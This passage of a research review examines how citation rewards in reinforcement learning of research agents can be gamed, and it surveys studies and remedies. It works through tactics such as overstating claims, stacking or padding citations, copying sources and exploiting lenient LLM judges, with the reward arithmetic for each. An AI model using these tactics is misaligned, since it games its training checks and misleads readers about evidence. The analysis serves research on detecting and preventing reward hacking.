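GRPO then scores each answer's reward relative to the others in its group. Suppose the citation reward is the only reward, and the policy writes four answers: the honest, stacked, overstated, and on-topic but unsupporting versions. The mean reward is 0.8. The honest and stacked answers both get an advantage of $A_i \approx 0.8$, so GRPO reinforces them equally, and the overstated answer gets 0. But if the overstated answer appears with three unsupporting ones, the mean is 0.5 and the overstated answer gets $A_i \approx 1.7$. The model then learns to overstate, because the overstated answer was the best in its group.

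### When the answer has other citations

The 0.4 for an unsupporting citation comes entirely from $V$, the share of a report's citations that exist, so it isn't a bonus for every citation added. If a report already has other citations and they all exist, $V$ is 1 and another real citation can't raise it.

Take an answer with two claims, the first of which has an honest citation. The second needs a source. The rewards for different ways of handling the second claim are:

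| Second claim | Average $f(c)$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No citation | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Unsupporting citation | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Citation judged partly supporting | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| Honest citation | 1 | 1.0 |

The unsupporting citation does not increase the reward. If the second claim were a remark that needed no source, such as "The next section is about diet," the answer would earn 1.0 without a citation there and only 0.7 with an unsupporting one. The finished DR Tulu model averaged 35.8 citations per answer on one benchmark, so the case where a bare citation earns 0.4 must be rare.

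However, an unsupporting citation on a claim that needs a source doesn't lower the reward either. If the judge wrongly calls it partly supporting, the reward rises from 0.7 to 0.9. A model that attaches its best guess to every such claim never scores lower than one that leaves the difficult claims uncited, and it scores higher whenever the judge makes a mistake in its favor. Under the 2024 reward, each failed guess would have lowered the reward by 0.2. Nobody has shown that DR Tulu learned to guess, but its reward doesn't discourage guessing.

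### Rewarding the form of citations

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained another agent from Qwen3-8B and adapted DR Tulu's citation reward. They kept the per-claim average of $f(c)$ at 60% of it, but replaced the share of existing identifiers with a more elaborate score for form:

$$R_{\text{form}} = v\,m\,(0.7 + 0.1\,d + 0.2\,k)$$

Here $v$ is the share of identifiers that exist, and $m$ is the share of the report's cited claims that are at least 18 characters long. The spread score $d$ is highest when citations are evenly distributed through the text. The count score $k$ is the number of different existing sources divided by six, capped at 1. The formula does not depend on whether a source supports a claim.

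Looking only at this part would make DeepRubric's reward seem much easier to satisfy than it is. The full reward for a report is

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

and the score for form makes up 40% of $R_{\text{cite}}$, or 8% of the total. The support check makes up 12%. Another 4% comes from $R_{\text{format}}$, which includes credit for having any citations at all. A report with six evenly spread citations that support nothing would therefore collect 0.12 of the 0.24 available for citing, while a report that cited nothing and needed sources throughout would collect none of it.

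DeepRubric's count score also slightly rewards stacking sources, whereas padding does not affect DR Tulu's reward. Going from one source to six adds about 0.17 to the score for form, which adds 0.013 to the total. The extra sources can all go on a single claim, since the judge again reads them together.

The rubrics make up half of the reward, but they test whether the report is correct and well reasoned, not whether its citations are good. To write them, Zhu and colleagues had a language model break a topic into smaller questions and collect documents on each. About 58% of the resulting criteria are factual, and for these the judge compares the report with the collected documents. In a test on 750 pairs of reports, the original scored higher than a copy with three to five false details in 93.9% of cases. So this reward would probably penalize a false number, but it wouldn't penalize a true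 one cited to the wrong source, like the vaccine efficacy figure that cited an eye study.

The balance between the rewards also matters for overstatement. In a report with 20 claims, overstating one so that it goes from fully to partly supported lowers the total reward by 0.002. A report has about seven rubric criteria on average, each scored from 0 to 4. If the criteria have equal weights and the bolder claim raises one score by one point, the total reward rises by about 0.018, nine times the loss. We don't know whether bolder claims earn higher rubric scores, but if they do, the citation reward would do little to discourage them.

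The judge might miss the overstatement. Its instructions count a claim as "fully supported" when "most information in the statement" comes from the source. The main elements of "Daily walking improves sleep" also appear in the nurse survey, so a judge could reasonably give the claim full marks. The instructions also allow "partially supported" when a small portion of the claim contradicts the source. In the contradicted version of the nurse example, only the word "worse" is wrong, so a judge that followed the instructions literally could give it 0.5 for support.

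### Checking a chain of evidence

DR Tulu and DeepRubric both score claims one at a time, so a report could earn a perfect citation score with well-sourced facts that don't help answer the question. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) proposes Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) to prevent this. CaRR works on artificial questions that have a short answer and take several steps to solve.

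Suppose a question asks for the city of the hospital where a researcher surveyed 120 nurses about walking and sleep. Before training, a language model breaks the question into statements with blanks:

1. Survey A asked 120 nurses about walking and sleep.
2. Survey A took place at hospital B.
3. Hospital B is in city C.

After the agent answers, a judge looks for the names that fill the blanks. It then checks each completed statement against the pages the answer cites, using the text the agent saw during its search. A program then starts from the answer, city C, follows the supported statements from name to name, and counts only the statements it can reach. If the cited pages support statements 1 and 3 but not 2, nothing connects the survey to the hospital, and the score is 1/3 instead of 2/3.

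The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}}\,(0.7 + 0.3\,\hat{R}_{\text{chain}})$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for the right city and 0 for a wrong one, and $\hat{R}_{\text{chain}}$ is the chain score divided by the best chain score in the group. A right answer with no evidence earns 0.7, and a wrong answer earns nothing however well the agent documents it. Because of the division, a chain with only one supported statement out of three earns full marks if no other answer in the group has a better one.

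Removing the chain test lowered a small model's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 36.6% to 31.9%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to agents having learned to satisfy individual statements with names that had nothing to do with the final answer. This would be a clear case of training that teaches a model to collect genuine but useless evidence. But they don't report how often it happened, so the main evidence for it is the drop in accuracy, which could have other causes.

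Rewarding evidence in wrong answers lowered the average even more, to 27.1%, below the 30.3% the model scored before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found that when few answers in a group were right, some wrong ones received above-average rewards.

CaRR also has gaps as a citation check. The judge pools all the cited pages, so a statement can pass even when the link beside it leads to the wrong page. Pooling also encourages the agent to cite as many pages as possible, so Zhang and colleagues count at most 20. The check covers only the statements implied by the question, not the rest of the agent's explanation. It also needs questions that break down neatly into steps, which most research questions don't.

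### Rewarding the human author's choice

The reward doesn't need a support judge if the right source is already known. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) took passages from published computer science papers, removed the citation from each, and had a 4-billion-parameter model search for the missing paper. The reward was 1 if the model selected the paper the human author cited, and 0 otherwise.

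Training on only 350 passages raised accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8% on 299 passages from later papers. Most of the gain came from better searching. The right paper appeared in the search results for 68.1% of the passages, up from 58.6%, and when it did, the model chose it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%. The model also improved by 11 points on biomedical passages, although it had trained only on computer science.

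The reward is very easy to compute, and there is no judge for the model to fool. The model also can't invent a reference, because it has to choose a paper from its search results. But the reward is only as good as the human citations, and people misquote their sources too. If a passage about walking and sleep mistakenly cited the night-shift paper, the model would earn 1 for choosing that paper and 0 for choosing the nurse survey. It would also earn 0 for choosing a second survey that supported the passage just as well.

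How the passages were selected may add to the problem. Choi and colleagues kept a passage only if a search using its own words returned the cited paper among the top 20 results. This ensures that the task is possible, but it favors papers that share vocabulary with the passage. Searching for a passage's first eight significant words and submitting the top result was right 35% of the time. A model trained on such examples might get better at matching topics but not at recognizing support. Choi and colleagues treat checking for support as a separate step that should follow.

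### The judge inside the training loop

A reward based on support requires a judge to check many citations. DR Tulu's training ran for 4,000 steps, each with 32 questions and eight answers per question, or 256 answers. At 35.8 citations per answer, the judge would have to assess about 9,000 citations per step for both support and relevance.

This rules out the most careful checks described earlier, and the published systems use judges that are fairly cheap to run, on short snippets. Zhang and colleagues found that their judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with human verdicts on 95.1% of 164 statements. The statements came from only ten answers, all written before reinforcement learning began, so the test doesn't show how accurate the judge remained on answers from a model that had spent many training steps learning what the judge accepts.

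DR Tulu scored almost as well when it was trained with a weaker judge. Shao and colleagues replaced the GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model they had started training from, for both judging answers and writing rubrics. After 1,000 steps, the score on SQAv2, a benchmark of 100 questions about the scientific literature, was 85.3, compared with 85.8 with the GPT models. Citation precision and recall make up half of that score, so the weaker judge can't have harmed citations much, at least as measured by the benchmark's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

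But a high training reward doesn't guarantee a good benchmark result. When Shao and colleagues skipped the worked examples and went straight to reinforcement learning, the model earned a higher training reward than the standard version but did much worse on the benchmarks. Among several possible explanations, they suggest that the model had learned to exploit the training judge's preferences. This result concerns the whole reward, and they don't say whether citations played a part.

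### Switching the citation reward off

DR Tulu's main training run provides some evidence of what happens when a model is no longer rewarded for good citations. Shao and colleagues turned the citation reward off after step 650 because they found that it had converged and no longer improved performance, while calls to the judge were slowing training dramatically. They turned it on again for steps 3,350 to 4,000 because citation performance had dropped.

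They give no figures for the drop, but the table below shows the surrounding scores on SQAv2. Shao and colleagues report the first and last rows, and Zhu and colleagues list the middle two.

| Point in training | Citation reward | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Not yet used | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| Step 1,000 | Off for 350 steps | 90.6 | 76.1 |
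| Step 1,900 | Off for 1,250 steps | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| Final model | On again for the last 650 steps | 90.5 | 71.6 |

Citations improved greatly during reinforcement learning. The benchmark uses a different judge from the one in training, so the model can't have learned only the training judge's quirks. But nobody ran the first 650 steps without the citation reward, so some of the improvement could come from the rubrics or from the credit for correct formatting, which also required a citation.

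The declines after step 1,000 are small, and some of the movement is probably noise. Two of DR Tulu's tables report different overall SQAv2 scores for the final model, 88.3 and 87.2, with the same browsing tool. Recall was no higher after the reward had been on again for 650 steps than at step 1,900. If the drop that worried Shao and colleagues was in recall, the reward may have stopped it without reversing it.

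They also ran a more controlled comparison, training two copies of the step-650 model to step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without. The average score on four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without. On SQAv2 the scores were 86.4 and 86.7, so a collapse in citation quality without the reward is very unlikely. If precision and recall had each fallen by five points, the other two parts of the score would have had to rise by about as much to offset the drop.

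This result is compatible with the later drop because the comparison lasted only 650 steps, while the main run went 2,700 steps without the reward. Both copies had also learned to cite while the reward was on. The comparison therefore shows that a model can keep the habit for a while without further reward, but not that the reward was unnecessary for learning it.

The later drop suggests that the habit eventually weakens. But the main run had no parallel copy that kept the reward on, and other things went wrong during those 2,700 steps. For example, searches failed because the team repeatedly ran out of credit for its search service. The record also doesn't show whether the model had started leaving out citations or attaching worse ones.

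Individual citations from the trained model can still look doubtful. Shao and colleagues print one of its answers, about a mutation linked to migraine. The answer states that variant catalogs "emphasize the need for functional characterization" of such mutations, and cites a page titled "Total 90 pathogenic variants reported for Spinocerebellar ataxia type 6". A list of variants probably doesn't contain that advice, but the title alone isn't enough to be sure.

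Two other experiments compared training with and without citation rewards from the same starting point. Zhang and colleagues looked at questions that all their agents had solved. Each had 10.1 statements to support on average. The cited pages supported 6.2 of them before reinforcement learning, 5.3 after training on correct answers alone, and 6.6 after training with CaRR. The agent trained only on correct answers also cited slightly fewer pages than before.

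Huang and colleagues found a larger effect when they removed both citation rewards and kept the one for correctness. On ASQA, citation recall was 49.5%, compared with 77.7% with all three rewards, and precision was 67.5%, compared with 75.0%. Precision covers only the citations that a model writes, so the larger gap in recall suggests that recall fell mostly because the model left more sentences uncited. On ELI5, the two gaps were closer in size, at 20 points for recall and 13 for precision, so the citations themselves had probably become worse there too.

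## Telling learned gaming from ordinary error

A model that cites the night-shift paper for a claim about walking may have learned in training that any plausible link earns reward, or it may have made an ordinary mistake. The citation looks the same either way, so telling the two apart requires evidence about what makes such citations more or less common.

There are at least four possible explanations, and several can be true of the same model:

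| Explanation | What should change the rate of unsupporting citations |
|---|---|
| Training rewarded them | Rewarding citations without checking support should raise it, and adding a support check should lower it |
| The model retrieves badly | Giving the model the right documents should lower it |
| The model loses track of its sources | Fewer documents and fewer handoffs should lower it, with no retraining |
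| The model obeys an instruction to cite | Dropping the instruction, or letting the model say that it has no source, should lower it |

These predictions overlap. A model that had learned to cite anything would also do better when given the right documents, because those would be the easiest to cite. Only changing the reward distinguishes learned gaming from the other three.

The cleanest experiment would be to train three copies of one model from the same checkpoint, on the same questions and with the same search tool. One copy would get no citation reward, another a reward for every link to a real document, and the third a reward only for citations that pass a support check. A judge not used in training would then measure what share of each copy's real citations fail to support their claims, rather than the total, because a copy that cites more will also produce more bad citations. The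 same design would work for tool-call hacking, in which an agent runs searches to earn reward and ignores the results.

DR Tulu's paired runs come close to a test that could separate learned gaming from ordinary error. But Shao and colleagues reported only overall benchmark scores for those runs, not how often the citations supported the claims, and they did not train a copy of the model that was rewarded for links alone.

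### Asking a model for citations

The largest study of this question, Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), covers fabricated references, not real ones that fail to support a claim. Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis before querying any model. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. A third had well-known sources, a third had real but rarely cited ones, and a third asked about work that does not exist.

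Twelve checkpoints from three model families answered without a search tool. Each family had one checkpoint from each of four stages: the base model, trained only to predict text; the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers; the model after preference training on pairs of better and worse answers; and the final release. The last three count as post-trained. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated reference.

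| Checkpoints | Question alone | With a request for at least two citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. Answer length doesn't explain the rise in fabrication in post-trained models, because asking for a long answer without mentioning citations led to 28 points less fabrication than asking for citations.

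Base models rarely cite at all, so the fall in their fabrication isn't a sign of caution. Only 5.3% of the OLMo-2 base model's answers contained a citation. Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints, and the difference shrank to 41.5 points. The rise in post-trained models held up, but the fall in base models did not hold for every family. One of the added checkpoints, the Qwen2.5-72B base model, fabricated in 71.7% of answers when asked for citations, up from 47.8%.

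Some of the rise occurs because an answer counts as fabricated if it has even one fabricated reference, so answers with more references are more likely to count. If each reference had a one-in-three chance of being fabricated, 33% of answers with one reference would count, and 56% of answers with two. Across the fifteen checkpoints, the request raised the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced this to 2.28 times.

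Naboulsi's main prediction about training failed. If models fabricate because training rewards it, fabrication should rise most steeply from stage to stage on questions with obscure sources, which a model can't recall but can easily imitate. Fabrication on those questions did rise, from 4.8% of answers in base models to 56.7% in the final releases, but it rose about as steeply on questions with well-known sources. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen, it had an 83% chance, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

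The timing also counts against the reward explanation. Supervised fine-tuning multiplied the odds of fabrication by about 10. Preference training raised them to about 17 times their original level, and the final stage added nothing. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates example answers and no grader scores what it writes, so most of the rise came before the model was rewarded for its own answers. Rewards could still have contributed indirectly if the example answers came from models that had been rewarded for citing.

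In a separate experiment, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model that used only surface features: the number of citations, their format, and the plausibility of author names and venues. It preferred the post-trained OLMo-2 model's answers to the base model's in 86% of pairs. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, the preference fell to 51.6%, and 856 of those 904 pairs were ties, so the preference model was rewarding the number of citations. This shows that a grader that counts citations would favor the models that fabricate more, but not that the developers of these models used such a grader. Half of the answers in the preference model's training data came from post-trained models. If it learned to prefer that half, which seems likely, the 86% mostly reflects that post-trained models cite more.

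Naboulsi answers the title question "possibly, but not proven". The main rival explanation is obedience. Post-trained models do what users ask, and a model without a search tool can only supply two citations by remembering them or making them up. Naboulsi concludes that telling the two explanations apart requires changing the reward during training. The obedience explanation also applies to real citations, since an agent that has to cite every claim and has found only the night-shift paper may well cite it.

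The study also planned a category for real works cited for claims they don't support, which Naboulsi considered a cleaner sign of reward hacking because it controls for whether the model can find a real work. The category ended up empty because the LLM judge was instructed not to assess support. The fabrication rates are also approximate. A single person hand-checked a sample and found that 48 of the 60 references the judge had called fabricated actually were.

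### Rewarding references that exist

A Stanford student project did change the reward. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO to cite real papers from memory. A program looked up every reference in two scholarly indexes, CrossRef and OpenAlex. For an answer with $N$ references, the reward was

$$R = \frac{N_{\text{valid}} - 2N_{\text{invalid}}}{N} - 0.1\,\frac{k}{|S|}$$

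where $k$ is the number of sentences without a citation and $|S|$ is the total number of sentences. An answer with no references got −1. An answer with a real reference on every sentence got the maximum of 1, even if every reference was about ship hulls. If rewarding existence teaches a model to cite real but irrelevant papers, it should happen here.

Goyal tested the model on 40 medical questions, with four answers to each. At the best checkpoint, the share of fabricated references had fallen from 85.5% to 76.7%, and the number of verified references had risen from 168 to 287.

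Goyal reports one clear case of a model citing irrelevant papers after training. The model was asked how cannabidiol, a compound from cannabis, affects liver enzymes. Before training, it cited a study titled "Effects of cannabidiol on liver enzymes in healthy volunteers". Afterwards, it cited better-known work on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Goyal attributes the change to a reward that depends on whether a cited paper exists, but not on whether it is relevant.

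That explanation is plausible, but this case supports it less than it seems to. Goyal chose this question because it had the largest drop in reward, so citing famous papers didn't raise the reward there. The model had probably picked up a general habit of recalling famous papers, which helped on most questions but failed on this one. Goyal also doesn't say whether the original liver study was real. Most of the untrained model's references weren't, so the model may have replaced an invented but relevant study with real papers that were irrelevant.

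Goyal's audit for reward hacking found no gaming in the trained model, but it didn't test whether references were relevant. It checked for recycled and duplicate references, citation markers that matched nothing in the reference list, sentences stuffed with citations, answers that scored well by citing very little, and suspicious patterns in the distribution of rewards. We therefore don't know how many of the 119 additional verified references had anything to do with the questions. Finding out would mean reading the 455 verified references from before and after training, which would take a few days.

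The model did adapt to the verifier in another way. The share of references with a DOI fell from 54% to 14%. The verifier seems to reject a real paper if its DOI leads somewhere else, but can pass it on title and authors if the DOI is missing. Some of the improvement may come from leaving out DOIs rather than remembering more real papers. The project used only one training run per setup, so chance could explain some of these changes.

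### Rewarding text that looks legal

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, used a reward with no check at all. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with

$$r = 1.0\,\tilde{c} + 0.7\,\tilde{l} + 0.3\,\tilde{w}$$

where $\tilde{c}$, $\tilde{l}$ and $\tilde{w}$ are the numbers of citations, legal terms and words, each measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped at 3. Whether the answer was right made no difference.

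On 320 test questions, the average number of citations per answer rose from 0.06 to 0.61. Answers also grew from 107 words to 193, but citations per word still rose about sixfold. This is good evidence that training can teach a model to add citations that nobody checks. It doesn't show how much of the increase came from the citation term, because no copy of the model was trained on legal terms and length alone.

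The trained model also mostly stopped answering the questions. The share of responses with a final yes or no fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Sahoo and Shenk call this abstention, but they acknowledge that the responses may simply have been cut off before the model answered. The prompt asked for the yes or no at the end, responses were limited to 256 tokens, and the reward for length pushed them up to that limit.

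The evidence for invented cases is thin. In 84 responses, a program found 12 case names, eight of them distinct. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times, and "Bowers v. Hardy" resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. But "Shoe v. Washington" is probably *International Shoe v. Washington*, since the program keeps only one word for each party. Sahoo and Shenk didn't look up any of the names in a case database.

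An earlier abstract by Sahoo and Shenk stated that 89.3% of the trained model's citations were structurally implausible, meaning they didn't have the form of a real citation. But the full paper reports that all 12 names passed the structural check. The average plausibility score was 10.7%, with responses that had no recognizable citation counted as zero. The 89.3% is probably 100% minus that score, so it shouldn't be quoted as a rate of invented cases.

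### Graders that give credit too easily

Goyal and Sahoo and Shenk used simple formulas as rewards. With an LLM judge as the grader, it is harder to tell whether a rising score means better answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a way to measure this. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they looked at the rubric criteria that the grader had just started to credit. They counted a new credit as wrong if three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all rejected it. The share of wrong credits is

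$$\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three models reject it.

| Domain | Weak grader, start to end of training | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% to 65% | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63% to 75% | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

The weak grader stayed the same throughout, so its unreliability alone can't explain the rise. The policy was producing more answers that this grader misjudged. Part of the rise could have come from the policy having fewer real improvements left to make, which would leave grading mistakes as a larger share of the new credits. But between steps 200 and 450, the policy also lost a quarter of its gains on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark.

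The researchers then had GPT-5.4 describe why each of 53,447 wrong credits had happened, and grouped the descriptions:

| What the grader did | Share of wrong credits |
|---|---|
| Accepted one part of a requirement with several parts | 32.9% |
| Checked only whether the answer was on the right topic | 21.1% |
| Inferred a statement that the answer never made | 17.9% |
| Overlooked a missing reason, contrast or qualifier | 16.6% |
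| Accepted a related but different concept | 8.3% |
| Accepted an incomplete list | 3.1% |

These criteria concerned what the answers said, not whether their citations supported them. But a support judge that made the same kinds of mistakes would pass the night-shift paper because of its topic, and would pass the nurse survey for a claim about both sleep and sick days. The mix of mistakes barely changed during training and was nearly the same for both graders, although the weak one made about seven times as many. So only a change in the rate of mistakes, not in their type, can show whether a policy has learned to exploit the grader.

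A strong grader didn't solve the problem of an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. "Cites credible sources" is a criterion of this kind.

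These experiments relied on weaknesses the grader model already had, whereas Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one deliberately in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as certain words, a particular format, kind wishes or self-praise. Because they recorded the ordinary score separately, they could see when the policy began to favor the bonus over the task. This happened in six of eight settings, between steps 68 and 478.

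The policy found a bonus sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. It found the bonuses for features about equally common in good and bad answers by step 116 at the latest, but took more than 450 steps to find the one for self-praise, which was more common in bad answers. This pattern comes from only six runs. How easily the model could produce a feature also mattered. Exploitation of the format bonus grew slowly, and Qwen3-4B produced that format only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly.

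Wang and colleagues didn't test a bias toward citations, but their results suggest that a policy would quickly learn to exploit one. Good research answers usually have citations, and an agent with a search tool can easily add another link. Their setup could provide most of what is needed to test this, with a support check as the ordinary score and a bonus for every working link.

Some developers already guard against this behavior. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a reward that penalizes irrelevant citations to prevent "citation hacking", in which an agent cites every document it has retrieved. The penalty is a sensible precaution, but it isn't evidence that an agent has done this.

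### Mistakes that start inside a research agent

An agent's design can also cause bad citations. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced mistakes through three open-source research systems. In each, a searcher collects and condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from them, and an orchestrator assembles the final report, so errors can enter at every handoff.

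For each badly cited sentence in a report, an LLM judge compares the sentence with the material its writer received. If the writer added something that wasn't in that material or mishandled the citations, the judge attributes the mistake to the writer. Otherwise, the judge repeats the test on the component that supplied the material. On 50 sentences, the method chose the same type of error as human annotators 76% of the time, so the shares below are approximate.

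In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the mistakes in final reports started with the orchestrator. About 31% of all the mistakes were hallucinations, meaning content that the component's input didn't support. Most of the others were citation mistakes, where the orchestrator had support for the statement but left out a citation, cited only some of the sources it needed, or relied on notes that had no citation. In MS-Agent, the final report sometimes cited the internal number of a note instead of a web page. This looks like a bookkeeping error, since no obvious reward would teach a model to do it.

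Components that handled one document at a time made few mistakes. AI-Q's searcher made mistakes in 3.8% of the snippets it copied from single pages, but in 62.0% of the sentences it wrote to summarize all of a search's results. Copying is easier than summarizing, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but MS-Agent's searcher summarized one page at a time and made mistakes in only 0.9% of sentences. If models lose track of which source said what, we would expect this pattern, and also the fall in support with more searching that Onweller and colleagues found.

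Hirsch and colleagues then changed AI-Q without retraining any model. In one version, they gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes. In another, they added a sentence to its prompt telling it not to use information without citations.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
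| Extra sentence in the prompt | 69.6% | 91.0% |

The standard errors for recall are between 3 and 4 points, so gains of 5 points could be partly luck. The rise in precision with snippets is more convincing, and it is more relevant here because missing citations don't affect precision.

If the gains are real, at least some bad citations come from how the system passes information along. That doesn't rule out learned gaming, because the models in these systems had already been trained with rewards that Hirsch and colleagues didn't study. TrajectoryKit, for example, runs entirely on a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. About 95% of the mistakes in its reports were hallucinations, and its orchestrator repeatedly attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source that didn't contain it. The model might do this because it is weak and mixes up its material, or because it was rewarded in training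 for specific, well-cited answers.

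## The gaming that remains and the remedy for each form

Even with a support check, the policy controls which claims it makes, how many it makes and which sources the judge will read. It can use any of these to raise its score without finding better evidence. Researchers have observed some forms of this gaming, while others are inferred only from the reward formulas.

| Tactic | Evidence that it happens |
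|---|---|
| Copying the source word for word | Developers give it as an example but report no rate |
| Padding with statements that need no source | It follows from the formula |
| Stacking citations | Trained models do it, for unknown reasons |
| Trading a failed criterion for easier ones | One study measured it in medical advice, not in citations |
| Searching and ignoring the results | There is one worked example and some indirect evidence |
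| Citing a source that played no part in the answer | Tests suggest it, about equally with and without search training |
| Relying on one-sided or false sources | Research agents do it, but nobody has traced it to training |

### Copying the source

A claim that repeats its source word for word will pass almost any support check. Shao and colleagues, who trained DR Tulu, mention verbatim copying to maximize citation precision as an example of reward hacking, but they don't report how often DR Tulu did it. A short quotation does no harm, but a report made of copied sentences can get a perfect citation score without answering the question.

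Their remedy is to write new rubric criteria during training. After the policy writes eight answers to a question, GPT-4.1 reads them along with their search results and proposes up to five criteria that separate the better answers from the worse ones. Some criteria are negative, such as "copies retrieved text instead of explaining it", and lower the reward of any answer that fits them. A program then deletes every criterion on which all eight answers score the same and keeps the five with the most varied scores.

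This works only while some answers still avoid copying. If two of the eight copy, the new criterion separates them from the rest. If all eight copy to the same degree, they get the same score, so GRPO can't learn anything from the criterion and the program deletes it.

Shao and colleagues tested the method on a different fault. They trained a model on a single request for a survey paper, and some of its answers unexpectedly contained Python code. These answers became rarer with evolving criteria than with a fixed rubric. Code in a survey paper is much easier to notice than copying, which GPT-4.1 can detect only by comparing the answer with the search results. In a cheaper version of the training, the model that wrote the criteria was given only the final answers, so it could not make that comparison.

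The main drawback is one more call to a strong model for each question at each step, or about 128,000 calls over DR Tulu's training run. A program that looks for long runs of shared words would use much less compute, but it would also penalize legitimate quotations and standard definitions.

Paraphrasing can have the same effect as copying. In DR Tulu's printed answer about a migraine mutation, the text inside the citation tags mostly restates simple facts, such as the mutation's classification in a database. The conclusion that the mutation probably makes a protein overactive is outside the tags. A reader may take the citations as support for this conclusion, but a checker that reads only the tagged text will never test it. The model may be following its instructions, which are to tag only the exact factual claim. The remedy is to extract and check claims from the whole answer, including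 its conclusions, though the judge then has to decide which inferences need a source.

### Padding with statements that need no citation

DR Tulu's reward gives full marks to an uncited claim if the judge decides that it needs no source. A policy can therefore raise its average by adding trivial sentences. Suppose that a report makes ten claims, all with real citations, but the sources fully support only five of them and give the other five no support. The average claim score is 0.5, and the citation reward is

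$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.7$$

If the policy adds ten sentences such as "The next section is about sleep", each one scores 1:

$$\frac{5 + 10}{10 + 10} = 0.75, \qquad 0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 = 0.85$$

Adding three trivial sentences raises the average claim score to 0.62, slightly more than the 0.60 that the policy would get by finding a good source for a sixth claim. With enough trivial sentences, the reward approaches 1, even though the sources still support only half of the claims that need support.

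Nobody has reported a model learning to do this, and Shao and colleagues' results suggest that DR Tulu didn't do it on a large scale. Its answers on one benchmark were less than a third as long as those of OpenAI's research agent, and its relevance score rose from 91.0 to 98.8 during reinforcement learning. However, trivial sentences that stay on topic may not lower a relevance score. The migraine answer also cites one paper six times for nearly the same statement, that only certain mutations cause this type of migraine together with poor coordination. If the grader counts each rewording as a new claim, repeating a supported fact raises the average just as trivial sentences do.

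The simplest remedy is to average only the claims that need a source. The report above would then stay at 0.5 however many trivial sentences it contained. This adds almost no work, because the judge already decides which claims need a source.

The corrected rule does not remove every incentive. If the policy drops the citation from one of its unsupported claims, the judge may wrongly decide that the claim needs none. The average would then rise to 0.6 under DR Tulu's rule and to 5/9, or about 0.56, under the corrected rule, so the policy would still gain from the mistake, but by less.

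A policy can also add trivial statements with good citations, such as "Nurses often work in hospitals," which get full marks under either rule. To stop this, the grader has to weight each claim by how much it helps answer the question. The LLM judge has to assess this too, and its assessment can also be wrong.

### Stacking citations

DR Tulu's reward does not penalize the policy for padding its citations with extra papers. The extra papers may even help, because they give a lenient judge more text in which to find something that resembles support.

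In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) train models to write peer reviews and authors' replies, with a penalty for "citation stuffing" when the "citation-to-source ratio" exceeds 3.5. They also limit the number of different references, typically to between two and five. A program can check both limits without a judge.

They don't define the ratio further. If it means the number of citations in the text divided by the number of different references, it misses the stacked nurse example and penalizes a harmless answer:

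| Answer | Ratio | Result of the ratio test | Citations that pass ALCE's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim citing the nurse survey and four padding papers | 5/5 = 1 | No penalty | 1 of 5 |
| Four claims, each correctly citing only the nurse survey | 4/1 = 4 | Penalty | 4 of 4 |

The limit on different references doesn't catch the first answer either, because that answer cites exactly five. The ratio test discourages a reviewer from citing the same paper repeatedly, which may be useful in peer review, but it doesn't stop a policy from attaching several papers to one claim.

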